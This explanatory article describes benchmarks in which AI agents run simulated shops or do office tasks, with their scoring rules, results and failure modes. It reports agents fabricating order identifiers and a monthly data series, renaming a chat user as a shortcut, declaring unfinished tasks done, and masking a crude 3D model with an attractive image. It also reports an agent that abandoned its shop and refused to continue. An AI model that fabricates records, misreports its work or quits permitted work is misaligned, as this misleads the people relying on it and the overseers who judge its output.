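# Benchmarks for AI agents that run organisations, and what they say about training

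## What it means for an AI agent to run an organisation

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through software tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed rules and a score. Most of these tests set work with a natural end, such as repairing a fault in a program or finding a figure in a set of documents. Since 2025 researchers have also built tests in which an agent runs a shop, a start-up or a supply-chain firm for hundreds of simulated days, or a real business for a few days. The score in these tests is mostly the money left at the end. The first well-known example was the simulated vending machine in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025). *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in the same family, lists successors that simulate a supermarket, a cross-border shop and up to four online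 stores that share a warehouse.

Most of these businesses are small for the word "organisation", and often consist of one agent, a bank account and some stock. As in larger firms, each day starts from where the last one ended. Backlund and Petersson wanted to understand why the models of early 2025 did well in examinations and programming contests but could not yet take over a remote job. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had guessed that the missing piece was long-term coherence, which means keeping to a goal, and to the facts already learned, over a very long run. A business made up of easy daily chores seemed a good way to isolate this ability. They also had a safety reason, since an AI system would need to acquire money in many of the scenarios in which it does serious harm. Their company wants to build such businesses as well as test them. *Andon Labs*, its entry in the directory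 of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives the aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop".

### One day at a kiosk

Suppose a language model runs a simulated kiosk. In the morning it receives a text with the date, the bank balance, yesterday's sales and a list of tools. It asks to open the inbox, and the simulator returns an email from a wholesaler offering lemonade at 90 cents a can, with delivery in three days. The model orders 60 cans for $54, sets the shelf price at $1.80 and calls the tool that ends the day. The simulator then works out how many customers came, what they bought and how much rent the kiosk owes. The simulated day has taken four actions, or steps, and the model now receives the next morning's text.

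The model only takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, includes the prompts, the tools, the memory and the loop that calls the model again after each result. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness can change the score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, picks a harness using a small set of practice tasks and adjusts it to remove spurious failures before the real test begins (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Backlund and Petersson instead used a basic loop, because a more elaborate harness might favour certain models.

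After some weeks, the kiosk's history becomes too long for the model to read all at once. The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at one time, and a harness may pass on less than that. In Vending-Bench, the agent usually saw only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 20,000 English words, and it had a scratchpad and databases where it could store information for later. At the kiosk, the wholesaler's email about three-day delivery may have dropped out of view by day 40. The agent can then use the delivery time only if it wrote it down and looks it up.

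A run is one complete attempt, from the first morning to the end of the simulation. Chance affects the model's choices and often the customers' purchases, so a single run proves little; METR does six runs of each of its tasks. A trace is the full record of messages, tool calls and results in a run. If the kiosk has sold nothing since June, a reader can't tell from the balance alone whether the agent forgot to order or ordered and left the cans in the storeroom, but can tell from the trace. The trace also shows what the agent had no way of seeing. The agent never learns directly how many people would have bought lemonade at $1.50, or whether another wholesaler would have charged 70 cents. Some facts that determine its results are hidden, which researchers call partial observability, and it must infer them from sales, replies and its own experiments.

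### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers often call these tests "long-horizon", but the term is ambiguous. It can refer to the number of steps an agent takes, the amount of simulated time, or the time a skilled person would need to do the work. These measures can diverge even within one test. A Vending-Bench run could last for 2,000 messages, and the longest-lasting model reached simulated day 222. A person using the same controls, with no prior knowledge of the task, got through 67 simulated days in five hours. At that pace, a simulated year would take a person about 27 hours.

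METR's "time horizon", the most quoted figure of this kind, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and, for most tasks, takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that gives an agent's probability of success for any human task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50 per cent. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person did. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of August 2025 whose horizon METR estimates at a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run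 to run on the rest.

METR published its latest measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's older task set had too few long tasks to support such a figure. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). METR has since added much longer tasks.

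The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's page gave a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 40 hours could become as low as about 17 hours or as high as 92.

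METR's one-week horizon can't be compared directly with the simulated year, so the difference in length doesn't show that the business tests are far beyond present models. METR counts a piece of work as one task only if it is coherent and can't be trivially split up, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The kiosk's year is somewhere between a single long task and a series of short ones. Most days repeat the same few chores, and the agent can skip a quiet day with a single call. But the cash and stock on day 200 depend on what happened on day 199, so the year can't be split among 365 people working in parallel. METR's tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent with a one-week horizon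 in software might therefore run the kiosk successfully for most of the year, or it might go bankrupt within a few months.

### Why length is hard

When METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. This is less surprising given how quickly small error rates compound. If each step is free of error with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability of completing *n* steps without error is *pⁿ*. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps, which would be an excellent record in any short test, has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 steps without a mistake. For an even chance, it would have to err no more than about once in 4,300 steps.

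This is the probability of a flawless run, but an agent can succeed without one because it can recover from errors. If the kiosk agent sets the price at $18.00 by mistake, it will see no sales the next morning and may correct the decimal point after losing a day's takings. If it catches nine errors out of ten before they do lasting damage, the chance of a run without lasting damage rises from 5 to about 74 per cent. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, when one error can lead to others. A wrong delivery date in the agent's notebook misleads it each time it consults the notebook. Success in a long run therefore depends heavily on whether the agent notices that something has gone wrong, and a short test gives it few occasions to do so.

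### Grading a task and grading a business

Some workplace benchmarks, such as TheAgentCompany, which places an agent in a mock software firm, grade each task separately. *AutoVend* notes that an ordinary evaluation ends with a completed task, dialogue or transaction, whereas in a business simulation a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made. In the case of the lemonade order, an examiner who looked only at the email might give it full marks for being polite and including the right address and account number. But if the email ordered 600 cans and left the agent unable to pay the rent, it would have ruined the business.

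For this reason, most business benchmarks use an outcome score, which depends only on the final state, such as the bank balance. The designer does not have to decide in advance which steps are correct, and an agent can do well by a route that nobody foresaw. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell from a low balance alone which of several thousand decisions caused it.

Some evidence suggests that the setting of a task matters as much as its length. Lee notes that tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and that goals may change as people work. OpenAI has tried to measure its agents on work of this sort. In its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The time horizon of a full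 week on METR's tasks looks generous by comparison. OpenAI and METR used different tasks and different tests of success, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits METR's own finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. METR's November update also included some work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

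### The same simulator as test and as training

A language model gets its general abilities from pretraining. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next word fragment well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text about running a shop, but it has had no practice at running one, so developers train it further. They usually show it examples of good answers, and then they apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to a higher score more likely.

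In the kiosk example, the developer might start four runs from the same first morning that end with $300, $500, $700 and $900, an average of $600. The algorithm changes the weights so that the actions in the two above-average runs become slightly more probable and those in the other two slightly less. This procedure repeats many times with many different tasks. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A simulator removes part of this difficulty by compressing months of trading into hours and producing a number at the end. But that one number covers thousands of actions, so the algorithm will reward a foolish purchase along with the sensible ones if the run as a whole went well.

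A training environment is a task with an automatic score that developers use to change a model's weights. A benchmark only measures the model, though the software may be identical. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion among three employees of the company, which makes such evaluations, Stephen Yang lists the same components for both: a prompt that states the task, an environment in which the model acts, and a grader that assigns the score. In training, an algorithm uses the score to alter the weights, whereas researchers read a benchmark score and may choose another training method because of it. A benchmark can therefore affect later models only through people's decisions. The speakers describe this as optimisation on two levels, and add that laboratories test hundreds of unreleased intermediate versions of a model. Mechanize has a commercial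 interest in the importance of good evaluations, but the distinction between training environments and benchmarks does not depend on that.

The two uses also call for different collections of tasks. According to Mechanize, developers want many varied environments for training and reuse each only a few times, because a model that sees too little variety does not generalise. A benchmark can consist of fewer, more carefully made tasks, which researchers run repeatedly. A single well-built kiosk might be a decent benchmark but poor training, because the model could learn the habits of that kiosk's customers and show no transfer, meaning no improvement on tasks outside its training.

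If the kiosk goes bankrupt on day 90, that does not by itself show that training must change. The model may lack a habit that more training could teach, such as checking deliveries against orders. Or the harness may have dropped the wholesaler's email, in which case a better notebook would help without any change to the weights. The simulated customers may have behaved unrealistically, or the run may have been unlucky. The remedies for these problems differ, and a developer who sees only the final balance cannot tell which one is needed.

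## Benchmarks that grade separate office tasks

Some benchmarks test an agent on individual office tasks, such as filling in a tax form or updating a project plan, rather than on running a company, and grade each task separately. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) has 175 such tasks, set in a fictional software start-up. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the start-up to test agents that have a much larger set of tools.

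### A software firm with simulated staff

The agent works on an isolated computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can reach four internal websites that run ordinary open-source software. GitLab holds code and technical documents, ownCloud holds shared files, Plane tracks projects and RocketChat carries messages. Xu and colleagues filled these sites with data from real software projects and material of their own. Before each task, a script sets up the necessary data.

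Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, plays the other employees in every run, so they stay the same whichever model acts as the agent. Each employee has a name, a job and a list of responsibilities, and answers the agent's messages in character. Some tasks depend on these colleagues. In one about a US tax form, two of the questions are ambiguous, and the agent earns 3 of the 8 points for asking the finance director, David Wong, about them.

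Twenty students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours writing the tasks, using a US government database of occupations as a guide. Software engineering accounts for 69 tasks, human resources for 29 and project management for 28, and most of the rest are in administration, data science and finance. Because programs had to grade most of the work, the writers favoured tasks with clear criteria for success and left out open-ended ones such as devising a new product. A high score would therefore show that an agent can handle well-specified office chores, but Xu and colleagues warn against inferring that it could take over a whole job.

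### Partial credit

Each task has several checkpoints, which are intermediate milestones worth a set number of points. A small program tests each one by looking for a file, comparing figures with the right answer or reading the chat log to see whom the agent contacted. In 51 of the tasks a language model helps with the grading, mainly where the agent has to produce free text. Xu and colleagues then calculate the score for the task as follows:

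score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *F*

Here *F* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it missed any.

In one example, the agent has to close a sprint, a short planning period in a software project. It moves the unfinished items to the next sprint (2 points out of 2) and tells the people responsible (1 out of 1). It then downloads the project's code but fails to run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover (1 out of 2). It never uploads the summary report (0 out of 2) or revises it after the manager's comments (0 out of 1). Half the score depends on the share of points earned, and the other half is given only for completing the whole task. With 4 points out of 8, the agent scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. An agent with 7 points would score about 0.44 and one with all 8 would score 1, so the last point adds more than the first seven together.

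Other benchmarks use different rules, so partial scores from different benchmarks are not comparable unless the rules match. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which tests agents on websites, uses the share of requirements that the agent met, with no bonus for finishing, and counts a requirement as failed if an earlier one that it depends on failed. If each of the five checkpoints in the sprint task were one requirement, the agent would score 2/5, or 0.40. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which agents gather and present information, includes a measure that averages the fraction completed within each checkpoint. On that measure, the agent would score 0.50.

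Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the first results for *TheAgentCompany*, from December 2024, completing 24 per cent of the tasks and scoring 34.4 per cent with partial credit. In a later revision, Xu and colleagues put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first, with 30.3 per cent of tasks completed and 39.3 per cent with partial credit. These two figures and the scoring formula imply that Gemini earned about 48 per cent of the available points on average, and about 26 per cent on the tasks it failed. Most of its failures were therefore not cases of missing only the last checkpoint.

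AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, an undated list of model scores, gives 52.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. This is probably a partial-credit score, since the list's scores for older models match the partial-credit scores in the original results. Scores for 2026 models are hard to find, so the results show how agents from 2024 and 2025 failed, and current agents may fail in different ways.

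### Where the agents lost their points

Agents did worst on tasks that involved talking to colleagues in RocketChat or using ownCloud's office software in a browser. They did better in software engineering than in administration, finance or data science, where many models did not complete a single task. For people, the order of difficulty would be roughly the reverse, since programming takes years to learn, unlike collecting figures from colleagues. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that developers have concentrated on programming, which has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while the records of administrative work stay inside companies.

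The harness complicates that explanation. Some agents got stuck in ownCloud at a welcome message that they had to close. The main harness, OpenHands, presents web pages to the model as text, and its agents often could not find the button to close the message. A second harness, OWL, uses images of the page. Its agents had less trouble with the message but clicked on the wrong elements more often. Overall, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 8.6 per cent of the tasks with OpenHands and 4.0 per cent with OWL. A failed checkpoint shows where the work stopped, but some of those failures should be fixed with a better browser tool rather than new training.

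Other failures are harder to blame on software. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi, and the agent declared the task finished without writing to her. Turing, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, describes a similar failure in its benchmark CompanyBench, where agents often got the analysis right but skipped the messages and task-tracker entries their instructions required. Another agent in the software start-up could not find the person it needed on RocketChat, so it gave a different user that person's name.

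### Experts and clients as judges

Checkpoints suit work that a program can verify. In early trials for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that a design could satisfy every item on a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked people to judge whole freelance projects as a client would. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's.

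The table compares the two. The later scores come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis published by the research institute Epoch AI, and from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Source | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly past projects that freelancers sold to the researchers |
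| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work | Three human evaluators, who decide by majority |
| What counts as success | The model's work is better than the professional's, or as good | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
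| Latest score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and The Decoder give 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. The GDPval score is older, and later models have probably passed it. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But that version uses a language model as judge and compares models only with one another, so it can't show how often they match a professional.

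In February 2026 the best scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that produces documents and spreadsheets, whereas freelance projects tend to produce things like animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. Models are generally weaker at visual and audio work. The grading standards also differ, since an expert grading GDPval can prefer one of two reports without asking whether a client would pay for it.

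The Center for AI Safety grouped freelance projects by how long they had taken people and found that models succeeded at least as often on the long ones as on the short ones. The Center concluded that METR's time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder, does not fit this kind of work. A model can take minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional would finish quickly.

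Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from the harness. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. By July 2026 the Center was allowing up to 24 hours and providing more than 30 professional applications and a second agent, which criticised the first one's work until the second agent accepted it or the budget ran out. The harness can't account for the whole rise, because Fable 5 scored almost twice Opus 4.8's 8.3 per cent with the same tools, although Fable 5 also had a larger budget to cover its higher price.

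Human judgment is slow and can be unreliable. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 public tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model. The judges could sometimes guess whose work they were reading, because Grok, a model from xAI, occasionally mentioned itself by name. Two experts agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement of 94.4 per cent, but nearly all the work was unacceptable at the time, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent of projects would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

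Attempts to replace the human judges have had mixed results. OpenAI trained a model to imitate its experts, and the model agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until its acceptance rate for older models matched the human rate, then used it on two newer models. It accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. The Center says this is because checking the work properly requires skill with professional software, which the judging model lacks, as do the models it judges. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model but used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room, so a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

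### A fictional bedding company

The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index come with everything the agent needs and little else. An employee usually has to find the right document among many wrong ones. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to restore this difficulty, which Weichsel's employer, Turing, published on 7 September 2026. It is set in Cirrus Sleep, a fictional company that sells bedding online. Finance and operations practitioners wrote more than 1,100 files to document the company's first year, including accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers and internal chat. Some of the numbers conflict by design. For example, the accounts and the online shop's export give different order counts, and the agent has to work out which one answers the question.

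The scored part of Turing's benchmark consists of 40 department-level tasks, out of more than 500 that the company says it has written. Despite the benchmark's name, none of these tasks involves decisions by a chief executive. The benchmark is unrelated to Princeton's CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated firm. Experts wrote a grading rubric for each task, and six models attempted every task once. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100, and on half of the tasks no model reached 50. These results come from the vendor, Turing, which offers samples to potential customers. The averages are rough, because a low mark on a single attempt may just be bad luck and, as Weichsel admits, the experts' own reference answers occasionally fail their rubrics.

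The errors he describes are more informative than the averages. Cirrus Sleep had recorded a revenue adjustment only by month. When a task required a reconciliation, one model divided the adjustment among individual orders and supplied plausible identifiers for them. Another model needed monthly customer figures that did not exist, so it invented a smooth series that summed to the correct annual total. A grader who checked only the total would have accepted the series, but the rubric exposed the invention because it also gave marks for where the numbers came from.

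*WorkWorlds* (2026) measured how much the surrounding company adds to the difficulty of a task. Agents did the same assignments in a full company that existed before anyone wrote the tasks and in smaller environments that experts had built around each task. They met 68.0 per cent of the grading criteria in the full company and 76.7 per cent in the smaller environments, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to about 16 points. Once agents had found the relevant evidence, they did about equally well in both settings. But they failed 175 times in the full company because they never reached it, compared with 63 times in the smaller environments. The search for evidence seems to account for much of the added difficulty, and a benchmark that supplies the right files removes that step.

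### What ends with the task

All these benchmarks end when the agent submits its work. In the sprint task, the agent gets full marks for moving the unfinished items to the next sprint. In a real firm this might overload that sprint and delay a release, but the benchmark doesn't simulate what happens next. At Cirrus Sleep, no task uses the output of another. This prevents answers from leaking between tasks, but it also means that a mistake in one task never affects later work. Turing plans to extend the company's records to four or five years. An agent could then study the long-term effects of other people's decisions, but it would still not face the consequences of its own. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work whose quality takes time to emerge, such as improving a website's position in search results.

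The agent also doesn't have to make limited money last. Mazeika and colleagues add up the prices of the projects that each agent completed acceptably, which came to $1,720 out of a possible $143,991 for Manus. But the agent loses no money when a project is rejected, and it never has to decide which projects are worth attempting. In the software start-up, Meta's Llama 3.1 completed fewer tasks than GPT-4o but cost nearly twice as much to run, apparently because GPT-4o gave up on hopeless tasks sooner. Xu and colleagues report the running costs, but these don't affect the score or reduce the money an agent has for later tasks.

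Separate tasks show whether an agent corrects its mistakes before it submits the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its files carefully, with no extra training, it looked at images of its own output in 97 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But the agent never meets mistakes that come to light only after submission. The agent that renamed a user on RocketChat, for example, left a false name in the company's directory. In a working firm, messages would have started going to the wrong person the next morning, and the agent would have had to trace the confusion back to its own shortcut and undo it.

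## Vending-Bench: a small shop simulated for a year

In Vending-Bench, unlike in those office tests, an agent faces the consequences of its own decisions. Backlund and Petersson published the first version in February 2025, and a harder second version followed in November. The early scores are now out of date, but the original paper is still useful because it explains how the simulated shop works and describes a run by a person as well as runs by models.

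### The shop and its tools

The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine, for which it pays $2 a day. The machine has six slots for small items and six for large ones. Deliveries go to a storeroom, and customers can only buy what is in the machine, so an agent with a full storeroom may still sell nothing. Money from sales stays in the machine until someone collects it.

The agent can search the web, read and write email, list the stock in the storeroom and check its bank balance. For physical jobs it instructs a second model, a sub-agent, which can fill the machine, set prices, collect the cash and count the stock left in the machine. The sub-agent stands in for a human worker or a robot. The agent writes its instructions in ordinary English and can later ask the sub-agent what it did.

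To get stock, the agent has to search for popular products, find wholesalers near its address and email them. The wholesalers are real companies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o writes their replies, using facts about each company that the simulator looks up through the search engine Perplexity. The replies arrive the next day. To buy anything, the agent must specify the products and quantities and give a delivery address and an account number. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they are in the storeroom.

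Each tool call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what customers bought and whether it has mail. In the first version, a run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Even an agent that did nothing could pay the fee for 250 days. The score was the agent's net worth, made up of its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock at its purchase price.

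The agent's history is limited to 30,000 tokens, so it has three places to store information, none with a size limit. A scratchpad holds free-form notes. A key-value store returns a saved fact, such as an account number, when the agent gives its exact label. A vector database finds notes whose meaning is similar to a query.

### One day's sales

When the agent first offers a product, GPT-4o invents three numbers for it, which stay fixed from then on. The reference price is what customers expect to pay, and base sales are the units they buy on an ordinary day at that price. The price elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 per cent. Backlund and Petersson describe the rest of the calculation in words. The simplest equation that fits their description is:

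expected sales = base sales × (1 + *e* × (*p* − *r*) ÷ *r*) × weekday × month × weather × variety

Here *p* is the agent's price, *r* the reference price and *e* the elasticity, which is negative. The last four terms are multipliers. The variety multiplier is higher for a good range of products and falls by up to half when there are too many. The simulator then adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and limits sales to the stock in the machine.

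The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose that cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 10 cans and an elasticity of −1.5. The agent charges $2.20, which is 10 per cent above the reference price, so the price term is 1 − 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.85. On a sunny Saturday in June the weekday, month and weather multipliers might be 1.2, 1.1 and 1.1, and a slightly cluttered machine might have a variety multiplier of 0.9:

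10 × 0.85 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9 ≈ 11.1 cans

If the noise is −0.3, the machine sells 11 cans and takes $24.20. The cans cost the agent $1.00 each, and the daily fee is $2, which leaves a profit of $11.20. On a rainy Monday in February, with multipliers of 0.8 for the weekday, the month and the weather, the machine would sell about 4 of the same cans at the same price and make a profit of $2.80.

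The agent sees its sales but not the reference price, the elasticity or the multipliers. If it raises the price on a Friday, sales may still rise on Saturday because of the weekend. It would need several weeks of records to separate the two effects.

In this example, the best selling price is about $2.17. A price of $1.80 would reduce the expected profit before the daily fee by about 10 per cent, and a price of $2.50 would reduce it by about 8 per cent. Paying the wholesaler $1.50 a can instead of $1.00 would reduce that profit by 38 per cent, even if the agent then set the best price for the more expensive stock. With these numbers, an agent gains much more from finding a cheap supplier than from refining its prices.

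### The results of February 2025

Backlund and Petersson planned five runs for each model. The table shows the results, the average day sales stopped for good, and the average day the history first filled the 30,000-token limit.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day context filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
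| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest average net worth, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. In its best run, it tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and worked out that customers bought more at weekends. In its worst run, it sold nothing. Gemini 1.5 Flash owed its average to one good run, since the other four failed within a few days without a sale.

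Much of Claude's net worth was unsold stock. Of its five runs and the five by OpenAI's o3-mini, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. A different run had the highest net worth. In that run, the agent ordered new goods whenever the machine ran low instead of restocking it from the storeroom. The scoring rule counted the growing stock at its full purchase price, whether or not it would ever sell.

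The one human player, who used a chat window with the same tools, negotiated prices, tried a wide range of products and wrote suppliers' addresses on the scratchpad, but did not notice the weekend pattern. The comparison with the models is rough because the person stopped after 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's runs averaged more than 100. The human gained about $5 per simulated day and o3-mini closer to $4, although o3-mini ranks higher in the table. The player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the test, but nobody did further human runs to check.

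### How runs collapsed

Most collapses began with a minor misunderstanding about deliveries. After placing an order, the agent received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the sub-agent to fill the machine. But the goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would wait for the delivery email or check again in the afternoon. Many agents instead tried to solve a problem that did not exist and stopped running the shop.

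Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent failed to fill the vending machine and wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, although the rule concerns unpaid fees. It looked for a support team, which the simulator does not have, and then announced that it had closed the shop. The simulator kept deducting $2 a day. The agent reported these deductions to the FBI as an "automated cyber financial crime", and when the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476, enough to keep trading.

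Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the wholesaler had kept its money. Although the goods did arrive, it wrote to the wholesaler every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order of $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same kind of mistake about a delivery and later began to write sentences such as "I'll now advance the simulation to the next day" instead of calling the tool that does so. The harness kept sending reminders to use the tools, but o3-mini made no proper call in about the last 1,300 messages of the run.

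A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early in one run. More than 700 messages later, it began writing a story in which it checked its inbox. It then noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again, which the shop would have allowed much earlier, and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with different starting balances and daily fees. When the agent started with only $100, it sold far fewer units, and when the daily fee was $5, no run reached day 100. But too little money was not the only cause of the failures. Removing the fee did not raise sales, because the agent then tended to skip day after day without doing any work.

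### Did the agents run out of memory?

The limit on context does not seem to explain the failures. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, the agents with more history did worse. The amount of history made no significant difference to how often they used the note-taking tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary on its scratchpad every day and never retrieved it, though writing it may have helped the model reason.

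Backlund and Petersson also compared the day sales stopped with the day the context filled. If agents failed because a growing text confused them, the decline should come while the text was still growing. But Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input could not alone explain the collapses.

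The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its context filled on day 111, and its identical mean and minimum scores suggest that its figures come from only one run. The correlation across the other eight models is 0.81. This doesn't prove that a full context causes collapse, since a run that ends early makes both dates earlier. But seven of the nine models stopped selling after their context had filled, as one would expect if losing old information contributed to the collapse.

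The traces are better evidence that forgetting was not the main cause. In the typical collapse, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from the delivery date in an email about an order it had placed a few days before. Most models took a month or more to fill their context, so the email was probably still in it. If so, a larger context would not have helped.

### A harder second version

The second version takes several of its difficulties from real vending machines that Andon Labs had run in the meantime. The benchmark's official page, *Vending-Bench 2*, lists the changes. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices, or attract the agent with one offer and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers also try to get as much as they can, so the agent has to negotiate. Deliveries may be late, and a reliable supplier can go out of business, so an agent that has no other supplier is left with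 nothing to sell. Customers may demand refunds at any time. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did poorly under these conditions because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. In the cola example above, an agent paying $2.40 could make at most about a sixth of the profit available to one paying $1.00.

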